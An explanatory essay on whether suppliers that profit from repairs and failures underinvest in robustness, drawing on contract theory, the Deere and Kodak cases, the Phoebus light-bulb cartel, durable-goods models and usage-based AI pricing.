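# Suppliers That Profit from Failures in Defence, Software, Security and AI, and the Effect on Safety

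## How suppliers earn money when systems fail

Failure revenue is money that a supplier earns because a system it sold fails, or might fail. It includes the price of a replacement part, the labour to fit it, a yearly subscription for software fixes, and the fee for a second attempt when an automated service gets a job wrong. Suppliers of farm machinery, weapons, business software and artificial intelligence all collect some of it. People disagree about whether this money discourages suppliers from building robust systems, which rarely fail and cause little harm when they do. Some argue that a supplier who profits from breakdowns will spend less on preventing them. Others reply that buyers leave unreliable suppliers, which limits this effect, or that paid repair and monitoring make systems safer because they give somebody a reason to keep watching them.

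According to the *2025 Annual Financial Profile of America's Franchised New-Car Dealerships* from NADA, the US dealers' trade association, 16,990 dealerships wrote 276 million repair orders in 2025 and took in $164.6 billion from service and parts, 13.3 percent of their revenue. Some of that was routine upkeep, so the total overstates revenue from failures. Dealers averaged $494 in sales on an order that the customer paid for and $551 on a warranty order, so they do about equally well from either. The car maker sells the parts for repairs that customers pay for but has to pay for repairs under warranty, so the failure of a water pump it designed brings it income only after the warranty runs out.

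After-sales business also matters more to manufacturers than its share of revenue suggests. *Performance Contracting in After-Sales Service Supply Chains* (Kim, Cohen and Netessine, 2007) cites a 2003 Accenture study in which manufacturers earned 25 percent of their revenue but 40 to 50 percent of their profits from after-sales services and parts. General Motors made $2 billion in profit on $9 billion of after-sales revenue, a much higher rate than on its $150 billion of car sales. These figures are over twenty years old, and they too combine routine upkeep with repairs after breakdowns.

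### The kinds of failure revenue

Replacement parts and repair labour are the simplest sources of income from breakdowns, because the supplier charges for each failure. Many software vendors instead include patches, which are corrections to programs already in use, in a support subscription. The subscriber pays the same annual fee however many faults appear, and the vendor bears the cost of fixing them, so once the subscriber has paid, the vendor is better off with fewer faults. But a buyer who expected no faults would have less reason to renew.

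Suppliers of monitoring and security add-ons earn money from the risk of failure, even if no failure happens. For example, a firm that pays for a service to watch its network for intruders learns little from a year without incidents, because it can't tell whether the service worked or nobody attacked. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it.

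Many AI suppliers charge by usage, usually per token (a short piece of text), so customers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose an AI system completes a task with probability p, and the customer retries after each failure until it succeeds. The customer then pays for 1/p attempts on average, which is two if the system succeeds half the time and 1.25 if it succeeds 80 percent of the time. A supplier that made this improvement would sell 37.5 percent fewer attempts for the same finished work. However, customers also abandon services that fail too often and bring more tasks to those that work. Under outcome-based pricing, where the supplier charges only when the service completes the task, the supplier earns nothing from a failed attempt and still pays for the computing.

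### Aftermarkets and lock-in

How much a supplier can charge to fix a failure depends on who else could fix it. The aftermarket is the market for parts, repairs, updates and add-ons for a product already sold. A buyer can compare several makers before the sale, but afterwards may face lock-in, the inability to change supplier without a large cost. A farmer will not replace a six-figure tractor to avoid an expensive repair. An army is in a similar position if it lacks technical data rights, the legal right to the drawings, manuals and software needed to repair what it bought.

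The tractor maker John Deere makes the only software tools that can perform every electronic repair on its machines, and it used to supply the full version only to its authorised dealers, according to the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC and several states sued Deere in January 2025. In its amended complaint, the FTC alleged that dealers held 100 percent of the market for the restricted repairs and charged more than they could have in a competitive market, while Deere earned additional profit by selling parts. *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss, adds that the complaint cited internal documents in which Deere treated the repair limits as a way to expand its parts business.

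No trial tested these allegations. Deere called the suit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise a repair service it does not provide, but in June 2025 the judge accepted that the government had adequately pleaded a separate aftermarket for the tools and the restricted repairs. Raza (2026) reported in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* that Deere settled in July 2026. The settlement, which went to the judge for approval, requires Deere to make diagnostic and repair tools available to owners and independent shops. Because the lawsuit concerned who could repair a tractor and at what price, it is good evidence of how lock-in can raise the money earned per failure, but no evidence that Deere built tractors to fail more often.

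### A small model of the supplier's choice

The step from earning more per failure to building worse products needs an argument, and a simple model makes it explicit. Let r stand for robustness and c(r) for what that much robustness costs the supplier. Let m be the margin the supplier earns on each failure, and l the loss it bears on each one: free warranty work, penalties, damages, customers who never come back. Then

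profit = price − c(r) + (m − l) × failures(r)

More robustness means a higher c(r) and fewer failures. The supplier keeps improving the product as long as the next improvement costs less than it brings in, and it stops where

c′(r) = (l − m) × (−failures′(r))

The left side is the cost of a small increase in robustness. The right side is the number of failures it prevents, times the supplier's net loss on each. As m rises towards l, the right side and the supplier's incentive to spend on robustness both fall towards zero. For example, suppose robustness costs a fixed amount a per unit and failures equal N/r. The supplier then chooses r = √((l − m)N/a). If the net loss per failure falls to a quarter, robustness halves and failures double.

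When m is above l, each failure adds to profit, so the supplier does best with the lowest robustness that the buyer, the law or an acceptance test allows. Robustness can fall to that level without sabotage if proposals to fix recurring faults never get a budget.

The model's most contestable assumption is that the price is fixed. If buyers can see how robust a product is before they pay, a more robust one sells for more, which gives the supplier a second reason to build it. The model accounts for reputation through l. Much of the disagreement about failure revenue is about how large l is and whether buyers know enough for robustness to affect the price.

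For example, a redesign might cost the supplier $2 million and prevent 1,000 repairs. The supplier bills $8,000 for each repair, which costs it $5,000 to carry out, and each breakdown costs the buyer another $10,000 in downtime. If the buyer pays per repair, the supplier's margin on each repair (m) is $3,000 and its loss (l) is zero. The redesign costs the supplier $2 million plus $3 million in lost margin, leaving it $5 million worse off. If the buyer pays a flat fee that covers all repairs, m is zero and l is $5,000. The supplier saves $5 million in repair costs and spends $2 million on the redesign, leaving it $3 million better off.

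The redesign costs $2 million and saves $5 million of repair work and $10 million of downtime, so the buyer and supplier together gain $13 million under either arrangement. The arrangement changes only who receives that gain. The supplier will pay for the redesign only if its net loss, l − m, is more than $2,000 per failure.

### What one more failure is worth under each contract

The contract determines much of m and l. US federal purchasing rules are a convenient guide to contract types because they define each one, most recently in the *FAR Overhaul*, the 2026 rewrite of the government's procurement regulation.

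A time-and-materials contract pays for each hour worked and each part used. Under the federal rules, the hourly rate includes profit and materials are generally billed at cost, so the supplier earns more when a repair takes longer. In the regulation's words, the contractor has "no positive profit incentive" to save labour, so the government must supervise the work and set a ceiling price.

A cost-plus contract reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee. In the common federal version, the fee is fixed even if costs rise, so another failure brings the supplier neither profit nor loss. Agencies may not use the version in which the fee is a percentage of costs, where every extra dollar of repair work would raise the profit. Even with a fixed fee, suppliers have a longer-term incentive to let failures continue, because a system that needs constant attention is a reason to renew the contract,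 and a renewal counts as a new purchase with a new fee.

Some cost-plus contracts carry an incentive fee, an extra payment for meeting a target written into the contract. If the target is a total cost, a formula reduces the fee as spending rises above it, so the supplier bears part of the cost of each unplanned repair. Once the fee has dropped to the agreed minimum, the supplier loses no more money from further failures.

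The effect of a fixed-price contract depends on what the price covers. A supplier that provides support for a fixed price pays for every repair, whereas one that delivers the product for a fixed price and sells repairs separately keeps whatever it saves on design and charges for the breakdowns later. The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order, made fixed prices with "performance-based considerations" the default for federal purchases. It criticises cost-reimbursement contracts, which accounted for about $120 billion of consulting work in fiscal year 2024, for giving contractors little reason to control costs. That is a fair criticism of spending, but the performance-based half of the policy matters more for robustness, since a supplier can also control its costs by building a flimsier product. The order also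 exempts the pre-production development of major systems from its approval requirement for large contracts that are not fixed-price. During that stage, engineers make many of the choices that determine how often a system will fail.

A performance-based contract pays for a measured result, such as hours of availability, instead of for repairs. Airlines call this "power by the hour" and the US military calls it performance-based logistics. The supplier pays for the repair and also loses income while the system is down. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2009) used data from an aircraft-engine maker to test whether products fail less often under these contracts.

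The table applies each contract to the worked example, on the assumption that the supplier pays for the redesign. The 10 percent fee, the 20 percent share and the $10,000 deduction are illustrative.

| Contract | Supplier's result from one more failure | Supplier's result from the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per repair, or time-and-materials with the same margin | +$3,000 | −$5 million |
| Cost plus 10 percent of cost (barred in federal contracts) | +$500 | −$2.5 million |
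| Cost plus a fixed fee | $0 | −$2 million |
| Cost plus an incentive fee, supplier bears 20 percent of extra cost | −$1,000 | −$1 million |
| Flat fee covering all repairs | −$5,000 | +$3 million |
| Performance-based, with $10,000 deducted per failure | −$15,000 | +$13 million |

The supplier has a reason to act without being asked only under the contracts in the bottom two rows. If the buyer also reimburses the redesign, the fixed-fee supplier neither gains nor loses from it, and the incentive-fee supplier gains $600,000, because total costs fall by $3 million and it keeps a fifth of the saving. A cost-plus buyer can therefore get a robust product if it knows what to ask for.

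### Why the buyer does not simply pay for the redesign

A buyer that pays per repair would save $18,000 on every breakdown avoided, or $18 million in all. It could pay the supplier $6 million to carry out the redesign, and both would gain. The main difficulty is that the buyer has to know about the redesign and roughly how many repairs it would prevent, and the supplier, which does know, has no reason to mention it. This problem is called moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the cost and cannot see how much care is taken.

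Kim and colleagues modelled how the choice of contract depends on whether the customer can observe its suppliers' decisions. The customer runs a fleet, such as aircraft, and each supplier maintains one subsystem. The supplier decides how hard to work at cutting costs and how many spares to stock, and an aircraft stands idle when a part fails and no spare is in stock. If the customer can observe those decisions and write them into the contract, a fixed payment with partial cost reimbursement gives the best possible result, and no performance pay is needed. If the customer cannot observe them, a fixed payment plus a performance incentive gives the same result, as long as neither side is averse to risk.

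Usually the supplier or the customer is averse to risk. Failures are partly luck, and under the terms in the last row of the table, 200 unexpected breakdowns would cost the supplier $3 million through no fault of its own. A supplier that dislikes this risk will want a higher price to accept it. Kim and colleagues show that when either side is risk-averse, no single contract type is good enough, nor is any combination of two, and the best available contract combines a fixed payment, some cost sharing and some performance pay. Real contracts therefore tend to weaken the performance incentive deliberately.

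Their model also assumes that parts fail at a fixed rate. Suppliers in the model keep aircraft flying by holding more spares, and more reliable design appears only as something they may find worthwhile in the long run. In practice, too, a supplier can meet an availability target with more spares or more reliable parts, and will choose whichever is cheaper.

### Failure revenue and externalities

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Fraud committed with AI tools is one example. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the misuse of AI systems for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. The victims are often not customers of the company whose system produced the material, and the company earns nothing from their losses. Any fee it collects from the fraudster would be the same for harmless text of the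 same length.

In the model, harm to outsiders does not affect the supplier's profit, since m and l are both zero. Such a supplier will not spend money to protect strangers, but it has no financial reason to reject a safety improvement that costs nothing. A supplier with failure revenue can have a reason to reject even a free improvement. If the redesign in the worked example were free, the supplier paid per repair would still lose $3 million by adopting it.

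The difference also affects remedies. If a supplier is merely indifferent, even a small charge for each harm gives it some reason to take care. If it earns $3,000 per failure, the first $3,000 of any penalty only cancels that margin, and the penalty has to pass $5,000 before the $2 million redesign pays for itself. But a buyer can remove failure revenue by negotiating a different contract, while a scam victim has no such opportunity. The two problems can also occur together. If a hospital's records system leaks and the vendor bills the hospital for the clean-up, the vendor earns failure revenue, and the patients whose records leaked suffer a harm that appears in neither the vendor's nor the hospital's accounts.

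## The view that failure revenue weakens design

People who think that failure revenue weakens design argue roughly as follows:

1. A supplier earns more when a system it sold fails.
2. The supplier's design choices affect how often the system fails.
3. Buyers cannot see those choices, or cannot change supplier after they have bought.
4. Most of the losses from a failure fall on the buyer or on outsiders.
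5. So the supplier builds a less robust system than buyers would pay for.

The conclusion concerns a gap between what suppliers build and what buyers would pay for. Products can improve for decades while the gap remains.

### How well the premises hold

The main support for premise 1 is the large share of profit that manufacturers earn after the sale. Weapons makers have a similar source of income. *Congress Must Keep Right-to-Repair in the NDAA*, a November 2026 letter from the watchdog group POGO and its allies about the annual US defence policy bill, puts operation and maintenance at up to 70 percent of a weapon programme's lifetime cost. It adds, citing the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, that contractors sometimes deliberately bid low to earn the long-term profits from support.

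The 70 percent covers operating the equipment as well as repairing it. A supplier can also lose money on a failure if it has sold a warranty or a flat-fee support plan. A supplier that bids low gives some of its later profit back to the buyer through a lower purchase price. But a low bid doesn't improve the design, because the supplier still profits from each repair after signing the contract.

Few people dispute premise 2, but it is easy to overstate. Failures also depend on how hard customers use a machine and how well they maintain it. Designers trade robustness against weight, price and performance, so a short-lived product may be what buyers wanted.

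Premise 3 concerns both whether the buyer can see how robust the design is before the sale and whether it can switch suppliers afterwards. In some economic models of durability, even a monopolist builds products to last if buyers can see how robust they are. A locked-in buyer, however, may know exactly which part keeps breaking and still have no rival supplier to turn to. The premise is weakest for airlines and other large repeat buyers, which keep their own failure records and will buy again.

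Premise 4 can lead to the conclusion even if premise 1 contributes little. In the worked example, a supplier on a flat fee bears only the $5,000 repair cost of each breakdown and earns nothing extra from it. It would still turn down a $6 million redesign that prevented 1,000 breakdowns, because it would save only $5 million itself, although the total savings in repairs and downtime would be $15 million. Payment per repair widens the gap, but evidence that a product is less robust than its buyers would like does not show that failure revenue is the reason.

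### Three degrees of the charge

Critics use this argument to support accusations that differ a good deal in seriousness. The most serious is that a supplier deliberately makes a product fail sooner to sell more. A milder one is that the supplier neglects robustness work that would cut its revenue. The mildest is that it sells protection separately when it could have built it in.

Deliberately weakening a product needs the strongest incentive, because spending money to make it fail sooner pays only if the supplier's margin on a failure (m) exceeds its loss (l). Neglecting prevention can pay even when the supplier loses money on every failure, as long as prevention would cost more. A supplier can profit from selling separate protection even if no failure occurs, because customers buy it out of fear that one will.

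Each charge also needs different evidence. To prove deliberate weakening, a critic needs something like an internal document in which managers choose a shorter product life to increase sales. To prove neglect, the critic needs a proposal that managers refused even though it was worth its cost to buyers, or a comparison of similar products under different payment terms. A price list usually shows whether protection is sold separately, but not whether the supplier skimped on the basic product. Some customers may not need the extra protection and may prefer a cheaper product without it.

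Blocking independent repair, which the FTC accused Deere of doing, differs from all of these practices because the supplier can do it without changing the design.

### The Phoebus cartel

The clearest documented case of deliberate weakening is the Phoebus cartel, a mid-1920s agreement among the main European makers of light bulbs, including Osram and Philips. The federal judge Forman (1949) found in *United States v. General Electric Co* that General Electric's overseas arm did not sign the agreement but observed many of its terms.

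The members shared out markets and set a standard life of 1,000 hours for household bulbs. By the usual account, earlier bulbs had lasted up to 2,500 hours. The cartel tested its members' bulbs and fined any company whose bulbs lasted too long. A 1929 table set the fine in Swiss francs based on the number of excess hours.

Some members tried to get round the rule with bulbs designed for a higher voltage than the customer's supply. Such bulbs run cooler, so they give less light and last longer. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014), a blog post by the economist Timothy Taylor, quotes a letter in which Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained about them to an executive at International General Electric. He called this "a very dangerous practice" that was hurting the members' total turnover. He did not want the industry to return to long-life lamps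 after "very strenuous efforts" to leave them behind.

The makers could defend shorter bulb lives because a hotter filament gives more light per watt but burns out sooner. A long-life bulb therefore needs more electricity to give the same light. According to *Incandescent Light Bulb Lifetime*, a post on an internet forum, the extra electricity cost most users far more than they saved on bulbs, and few people bought the 2,500-hour bulbs sold for places where replacement was difficult.

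Rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose a 2,500-hour bulb uses 10 percent more electricity than a 1,000-hour bulb, and electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A standard 60-watt bulb uses 150 kilowatt-hours over 2,500 hours, so the long-life bulb costs an extra 75 cents to run. Its owner buys one and a half fewer bulbs over that time. Forman gives the American price of a 60-watt bulb as 45 cents in 1922 and 10 cents in 1942, so the owner saves about 68 cents on bulbs at the 1922 price, nearly enough to cover the extra electricity, but only 15 cents at the 1942 price.

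Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission accepted the defence in 1951. The article *Phoebus cartel* quotes the commission's finding that makers had designed ordinary bulbs for 1,000 hours both before and after the agreement, and that any standard life is a compromise. But the makers themselves had told the commission that 1,000 hours was the best compromise, and nobody had offered contrary evidence. The same inquiry found that companies with about 60 percent of British supply agreed among themselves which types of lamp to make, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1951), the record of Parliament.

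The brightness defence gives a good reason to make 1,000-hour bulbs, but it does not explain the fines well. If customers preferred bright bulbs, a member that sold dim, long-lasting ones would have lost business without being fined. The makers could answer that customers can't judge efficiency in a shop, so a rival might win sales by advertising long life and leave them with higher electricity bills. That could explain the fines, but Philips's letter was about turnover.

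The American evidence supports the same view. Forman ruled that General Electric had illegally monopolised the lamp industry. He accepted that a bulb's life is tied to its light output, but found that profit was a paramount concern when the company set lamp lives. He treated its power to set them for the whole industry as a mark of monopoly. He cited a Christmas tree bulb that the company promoted over another that lasted four times as long. He also cited flashlight bulbs. In 1932 a General Electric engineer reported that the company had cut their life from three batteries to two, and estimated that cutting it to one would increase the flashlight business by about 60 percent.

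Phoebus shows that suppliers will shorten a product's life when they can, but its fines show how hard that was to sustain. Each member could gain by selling longer-lasting bulbs than its rivals, so the cartel had to police them all. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Light Bulb Cartel*, it weakened in the 1930s as patents expired, outsiders entered the market and members quarrelled, and the Second World War ended it. Taylor notes that clear cases of companies lowering quality to raise sales are hard to find.

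The historian Markus Krajewski, quoted in Public Utilities Fortnightly, thinks the temptation to shorten a bulb's life may be stronger with modern bulbs, because few people would notice if one burned out after nine years instead of fourteen.

### Neglect without bad intent

Neglect can happen without anyone wanting failures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed this with a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Effort on one task makes effort on the others more burdensome, so pay affects what the worker attends to as well as how hard they work. Factory workers paid by the piece, for example, may produce more but take worse care of the machines.

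Their simplest case is a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can check whether the job finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. The contractor is willing to put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and detail, so the homeowner can ask for both. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, however small, the contractor puts all the effort into speed, because effort spent on detail earns nothing extra, and the job is worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even when the contractor is not averse to risk.

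If the tasks compete less sharply, some bonus is worthwhile. For a worker who is not averse to risk, the best bonus for each unit of the measured task is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose B₁ is $10 and B₂ is $16. If the worker drops half a unit, the best bonus is $2, below the $10 the measured work is worth. If the worker drops a whole unit, the formula gives minus $6, so the employer should pay no bonus.

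The same reasoning applies to a supplier with a limited number of engineers. The supplier can easily count and bill for repairs, but it cannot bill for the failures that robustness work prevents. If it earns $3,000 on each repair, it will tend to assign its engineers to repairs and delay the redesign until they have time, even if nobody decides to build a bad product.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a neglected task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for competing tasks. A buyer who can't measure robustness can therefore still encourage it by no longer paying extra for repairs. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite Laffont and Tirole, who attribute the use of cost-plus contracts partly to buyers' concern for quality. That supports the worry that the White House's preference for fixed prices could encourage flimsier products.

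The model fits a company less well than a single worker. A company can hire more engineers, so repairs crowd out redesign only if money or specialists are scarce. The paper's supporting evidence also comes from other settings. For example, when individual sales are hard to measure, electronics companies tend to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents. That suggests companies arrange pay much as the theory predicts, but it does not show how much repair income affects product design.

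### Who makes the argument today

In US politics, the argument comes up mostly in the dispute over whether the armed forces may repair their own equipment. Senators Tim Sheehy, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote a right-to-repair provision for the 2027 defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved it 27–0. Representatives Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, wrote another, which passed the House. POGO and its allies want Congress to enact either one unaltered. Both chambers voted for similar provisions in the previous year's bill, but negotiators removed them from the final version.

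Some military leaders agree. The second-in-command of the Marine Corps raised the problem in a letter while Congress was considering the bill, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026). *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) describes the opposing concern as industry's fear of losing revenue and control of its intellectual property. That fear supports premise 1, since contractors would be unlikely to worry about losing repair income if it were small, but it is not evidence that they design equipment to need more repair.

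The complaint about civilian products also crosses party lines. In *Manufacturers are rigging the repair market*, published in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, McGuire (2026) accuses manufacturers of squeezing out independent shops by restricting parts and tools. In *He Had the Know-How to Fix His Tesla*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Potts (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of car and tractor owners. Their objections to blocked repair support the lock-in half of premise 3 but don't show whether the products break more often than they should.

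Critics of large software companies come closer to claiming that failure revenue weakens design. Senator Ron Wyden, for instance, has accused Microsoft of profiting from security products that guard against weaknesses in its own software. The argument also extends to AI companies that bill by usage, where the charge that fits best is neglect. Because failed attempts already bring in money, a developer could put off work on reliability.

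## The view that competition and reputation keep suppliers honest

Many economists doubt that income from repairs leads suppliers to design much less reliable products. A buyer who knows that one copier breaks down twice as often as another will pay less for it, and the lower price offsets what the supplier hopes to earn on repairs. This holds even if suppliers care only about profit, as long as buyers know roughly how often a product will fail and have some freedom to buy elsewhere.

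### Bargaining over the redesign

In the worked example, the redesign would lose the supplier $5 million and save the buyer $18 million, so any payment from the buyer to the supplier between those amounts would leave both better off. An airline or another large customer can propose that deal itself.

A hundred small buyers with one machine each are unlikely to negotiate, but the sale price can have the same effect. The redesigned machine breaks down ten fewer times, which is worth $180,000 to its owner. If buyers know this, the supplier can charge up to $180,000 more per machine. At that price, it collects an extra $18 million from the hundred buyers and ends up $13 million better off.

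This reasoning drops the assumption in the small model that the price is fixed. Let V be what a machine that never failed would be worth to the buyer, k the supplier's cost of carrying out a repair, and d the buyer's downtime cost per failure. The buyer pays k + m for each repair, so it will pay at most V − (k + m + d) × failures(r) for the machine. If the supplier charges that price and offers no warranty, then

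profit = V − c(r) − (k + d) × failures(r)

The repair margin m drops out because the buyer deducts from the price exactly what the supplier will later add to the repair bills. The supplier now chooses as if it paid for every repair and every hour of downtime itself. Rivals would push the price below this maximum, but the buyer would still deduct the expected cost of failures.

The redesign can be profitable for the supplier even if buyers recognise only part of what it saves them. The supplier gains as long as buyers pay more than $5 million extra in total, which is 28 percent of their saving. That threshold rises with the repair margin. At a margin of $10,000 instead of $3,000, buyers would have to recognise 48 percent of the saving. Lock-in therefore raises both the margin and the share of the saving that buyers must recognise in advance for the supplier to gain from the redesign.

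### Swan's result on product life

In the early 1970s the economist Peter Swan showed that even a monopolist can have no reason to shorten the life of its products, although several earlier authors had concluded the opposite. Waldman (2004), in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, explains that Swan assumed that buyers care only about how many units of service a product gives, and that a product gives fewer units as it ages.

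Suppose light bulb buyers will pay 50 cents for each 1,000 hours of light, ignoring electricity, and a monopolist can make a 1,000-hour bulb for 20 cents or a 2,500-hour bulb for 30 cents. It collects $1.25 for 2,500 hours of light with either type. Short-life bulbs cost it 50 cents and leave a profit of 75 cents, while one long-life bulb leaves 95 cents. The monopolist will still supply too little light to keep the price up, but it will supply that light in the cheapest way.

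Swan's result doesn't depend on competition, which makes it the boldest part of this case. It also makes the Phoebus cartel puzzling. If buyers would pay more for longer life, the members should have sold long-life bulbs at higher prices instead of fining each other for making them. Their brightness defence is one possible explanation. Another is that buyers could not trust a claim of long life. *Planned obsolescence* (2007), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that when suppliers can't convince buyers that a product will last, the market settles on cheap, short-lived goods. The post considers the harm small because the low price compensates buyers for most of it. That may be right for bulbs, but a hospital or an airline loses far more from a breakdown than the price of the part.

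Economists spent much of the 1970s relaxing Swan's assumptions, and found that product life stayed efficient under some changes but not others. Waldman is surprised that they paid so little attention to the assumption he finds most doubtful, that a buyer can combine used products, such as two old refrigerators, into a perfect substitute for a new one.

He and others revised the theory to assume that each person uses one product at a time and that some people care more about quality than others. In this version, a monopolist does shorten product life, because customers can choose between new and old products, and the worse the old ones are, the more it can charge for new ones. Textbook publishers similarly release new editions that make used copies nearly worthless. Professors can choose among many textbooks, but students have to buy the one their professor chose.

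### Sellers who cannot commit

Swan also assumed that the seller's later conduct causes no trouble. *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (Bulow, 1986) showed why it can. After selling its first batch, a monopolist wants to sell more, and it no longer cares that the extra units lower the value of those its customers already own. Customers foresee this and pay less at the start. This problem is smaller if fewer of the early units survive.

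In Bulow's two-period example, the price of using a machine for one period is 100 minus the number in use. A first-period machine costs 20 to make however long it lasts, and a second-period machine costs 10. A monopolist that rents out machines makes 45 in the first period, builds them all to last two periods and earns 4,050. A monopolist that has to sell them makes 40 in the first period and builds them to provide only half as much service in the second, although longer life would cost it nothing. It earns 3,725. By the same arithmetic, it could earn at most 3,645 from selling fully durable machines, and its customers would be 320 better off than with the less durable ones.

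The general rule is that the seller extends product life until

cost of making one more unit last = C₂′ + S × f₂′ × R

C₂′ is the cost of making a replacement in the second period, and S is the number of first-period units that survive. The slope f₂′, which is negative, is the change in price when one more unit is in use, and R is the net increase in units in use when one more old unit survives. With only the first term, the rule gives Swan's efficient answer. The second term is usually negative, so the seller chooses a shorter product life than the efficient one. In the example, the right side is 10 − 20 × ½ = 0, which equals the cost of longer life.

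In Bulow's theory, competition makes products last longer. A seller too small to affect the price chooses the efficient product lifetime. A few large sellers have a further reason to build durable products, because rivals sell less when customers still own working machines. In his example where every lifetime costs the same to produce, none of a monopolist's products last into the second period, compared with 60 percent when two sellers compete and 80 percent when three do. But competing sellers would all earn more if they agreed on shorter lifetimes, as the Phoebus members did.

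Renting also removes the monopolist's problem, because a firm that owns the old machines bears the loss when their value falls. Bulow therefore predicted that dominant firms would sell more and rent less as rivals appeared. Between 1970 and 1983, sales rose from 27 to 58 percent of IBM's revenue and from 22 to 46 percent of Xerox's. He called these figures only loose support for his prediction, partly because tax changes were also making leasing less attractive.

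Defenders of the competition view can answer that sellers can commit themselves by signing contracts about future prices or building a reputation for restraint. Waldman accepts this for prices and thinks the original version of the problem is rare in practice. He expects more trouble with research spending and new models, which are harder to write into a contract. In the earlier *Planned Obsolescence and the R&D Decision* (1996), he found that a monopolist that sells its output improves its later products in a way that makes the earlier ones obsolete and lowers its own total profit. He later decided that this does not explain textbooks, because publishers stay in business long enough to earn a reputation for how often they revise.

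The sellers in these models shorten product life to protect the price of their next product, and they earn nothing from repairs. The models are still relevant to failure revenue because they show that informed buyers can lower a product's price without getting a better product, if the seller makes the decisive choice after the sale.

### Kodak and the price of repairs

Repair prices are one such choice, and they came before the US Supreme Court in a case against Kodak. Kodak had refused to sell spare parts to independent firms that serviced its copiers and micrographic equipment, and the firms accused it of monopolising the service market. According to *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak* (2012), a review of the litigation by the law firm Arnold & Porter, Kodak argued that it had no power over the price of new equipment, so if it overcharged for service, it would lose equipment sales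 to brands that were cheaper to maintain.

In *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that competition in equipment does not, as a matter of law, rule out a supplier's power over repairs. The federal government had argued on Kodak's side. The Court held that judges must look at the facts of each market, and it left open whether Kodak had in fact exploited its customers.

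Economists then argued over how often a supplier in Kodak's position would do so. *When Does Aftermarket Monopolization Soften Foremarket Competition?* sets out the two sides. Carl Shapiro and David Teece thought exploitation unlikely when the maker cares about its reputation. *Exercising Market Power in Proprietary Aftermarkets* (Borenstein, Mackie-Mason and Netz, 2000) showed that repair prices will exceed the cost of supplying one more repair even when equipment makers compete. Both sides largely agreed that competing makers can't keep the extra profit from repairs, because they have to offer cheaper equipment to win customers.

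Repair prices rise anyway because a maker can collect more from people who already own its machines. Suppose a maker has 10,000 machines in use, each with five repairs still to come, and adds $100 to the price of a repair. Future buyers who foresee the increase will pay less for a machine and more to maintain it, so the maker roughly breaks even on them. Present owners bought their machines at the old price, so the maker collects an extra $5 million from them. The maker holds back because it fears that owners will skip repairs or choose another brand next time. *Aftermarket Monopolization*, a later review of the economics, accepts that the incentive can exist even with competition and informed buyers, and treats its size as the open question.

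Owners who could easily change brands would not accept a price increase. The plaintiffs in the Kodak case described one customer, CSC, that to switch would have had to spend several hundred thousand dollars rewriting specialised software, and hundreds of thousands more reformatting data and retraining staff. Waldman quotes this evidence but doubts that Kodak trapped anyone by surprise, because many of its customers were sophisticated businesses, service was a large share of a machine's total cost, and long-term maintenance contracts were common. FindLaw's *Information Costs, Lifecycle Costs, Switching Costs, and Lock-In* argues instead that customers are often unable or unwilling to work out what a machine will cost over its life.

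Waldman thinks switching costs can even justify a repair monopoly. Suppose a new copier costs $6,000 to supply, but its maker can charge a locked-in owner $9,000. Independent repairers can keep the old copier going for $7,000, which is also what the work costs them. The owner repairs it, although replacement would use fewer resources. If the maker also controls repairs and adds the same $3,000 markup, a repair costs $10,000 and the owner replaces the machine. Competition for new customers returns the extra profit to them through lower starting prices. Carlton and Waldman conclude in *Competition, Monopoly, and Aftermarkets* that such results should make courts hesitate before intervening. American courts had already become reluctant to apply the Kodak ruling, according to *The Fall of the Kodak Aftermarket Doctrine* (2004), a commentary by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

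This debate is almost entirely about what buyers pay, and lower prices do not guarantee better equipment. If buyers expect every brand of copier to bring its maker $3,000 in repair profit, competition will cut $3,000 from the price of each copier. A maker that builds a sturdier copier will earn less from repairs, and it can charge more for the copier only if buyers can tell that it fails less often. A maker cannot raise the price of machines it has already sold by fixing them, so the reward for fixing them has to come through its reputation with future buyers.

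### Warranties as a signal of quality

George Akerlof argued in 1970, with used cars as his example, that buyers who can't judge quality will pay only for average quality, which gives sellers of better goods a reason to leave the market. The usual answer is a warranty, because free repairs cost more for a supplier whose product breaks more often.

Suppose a robust machine will need one repair during the warranty period and a flimsy one eleven, and each repair costs the supplier $5,000. If both suppliers add $20,000 to the price for a warranty, the supplier of the robust machine gains $15,000 and the supplier of the flimsy one loses $35,000. The supplier of the flimsy machine will not copy the offer, so buyers can take the warranty as a sign that a machine is robust. Like the flat repair fee, the warranty also gives the supplier a reason to prevent failures, even if no buyer reads the terms.

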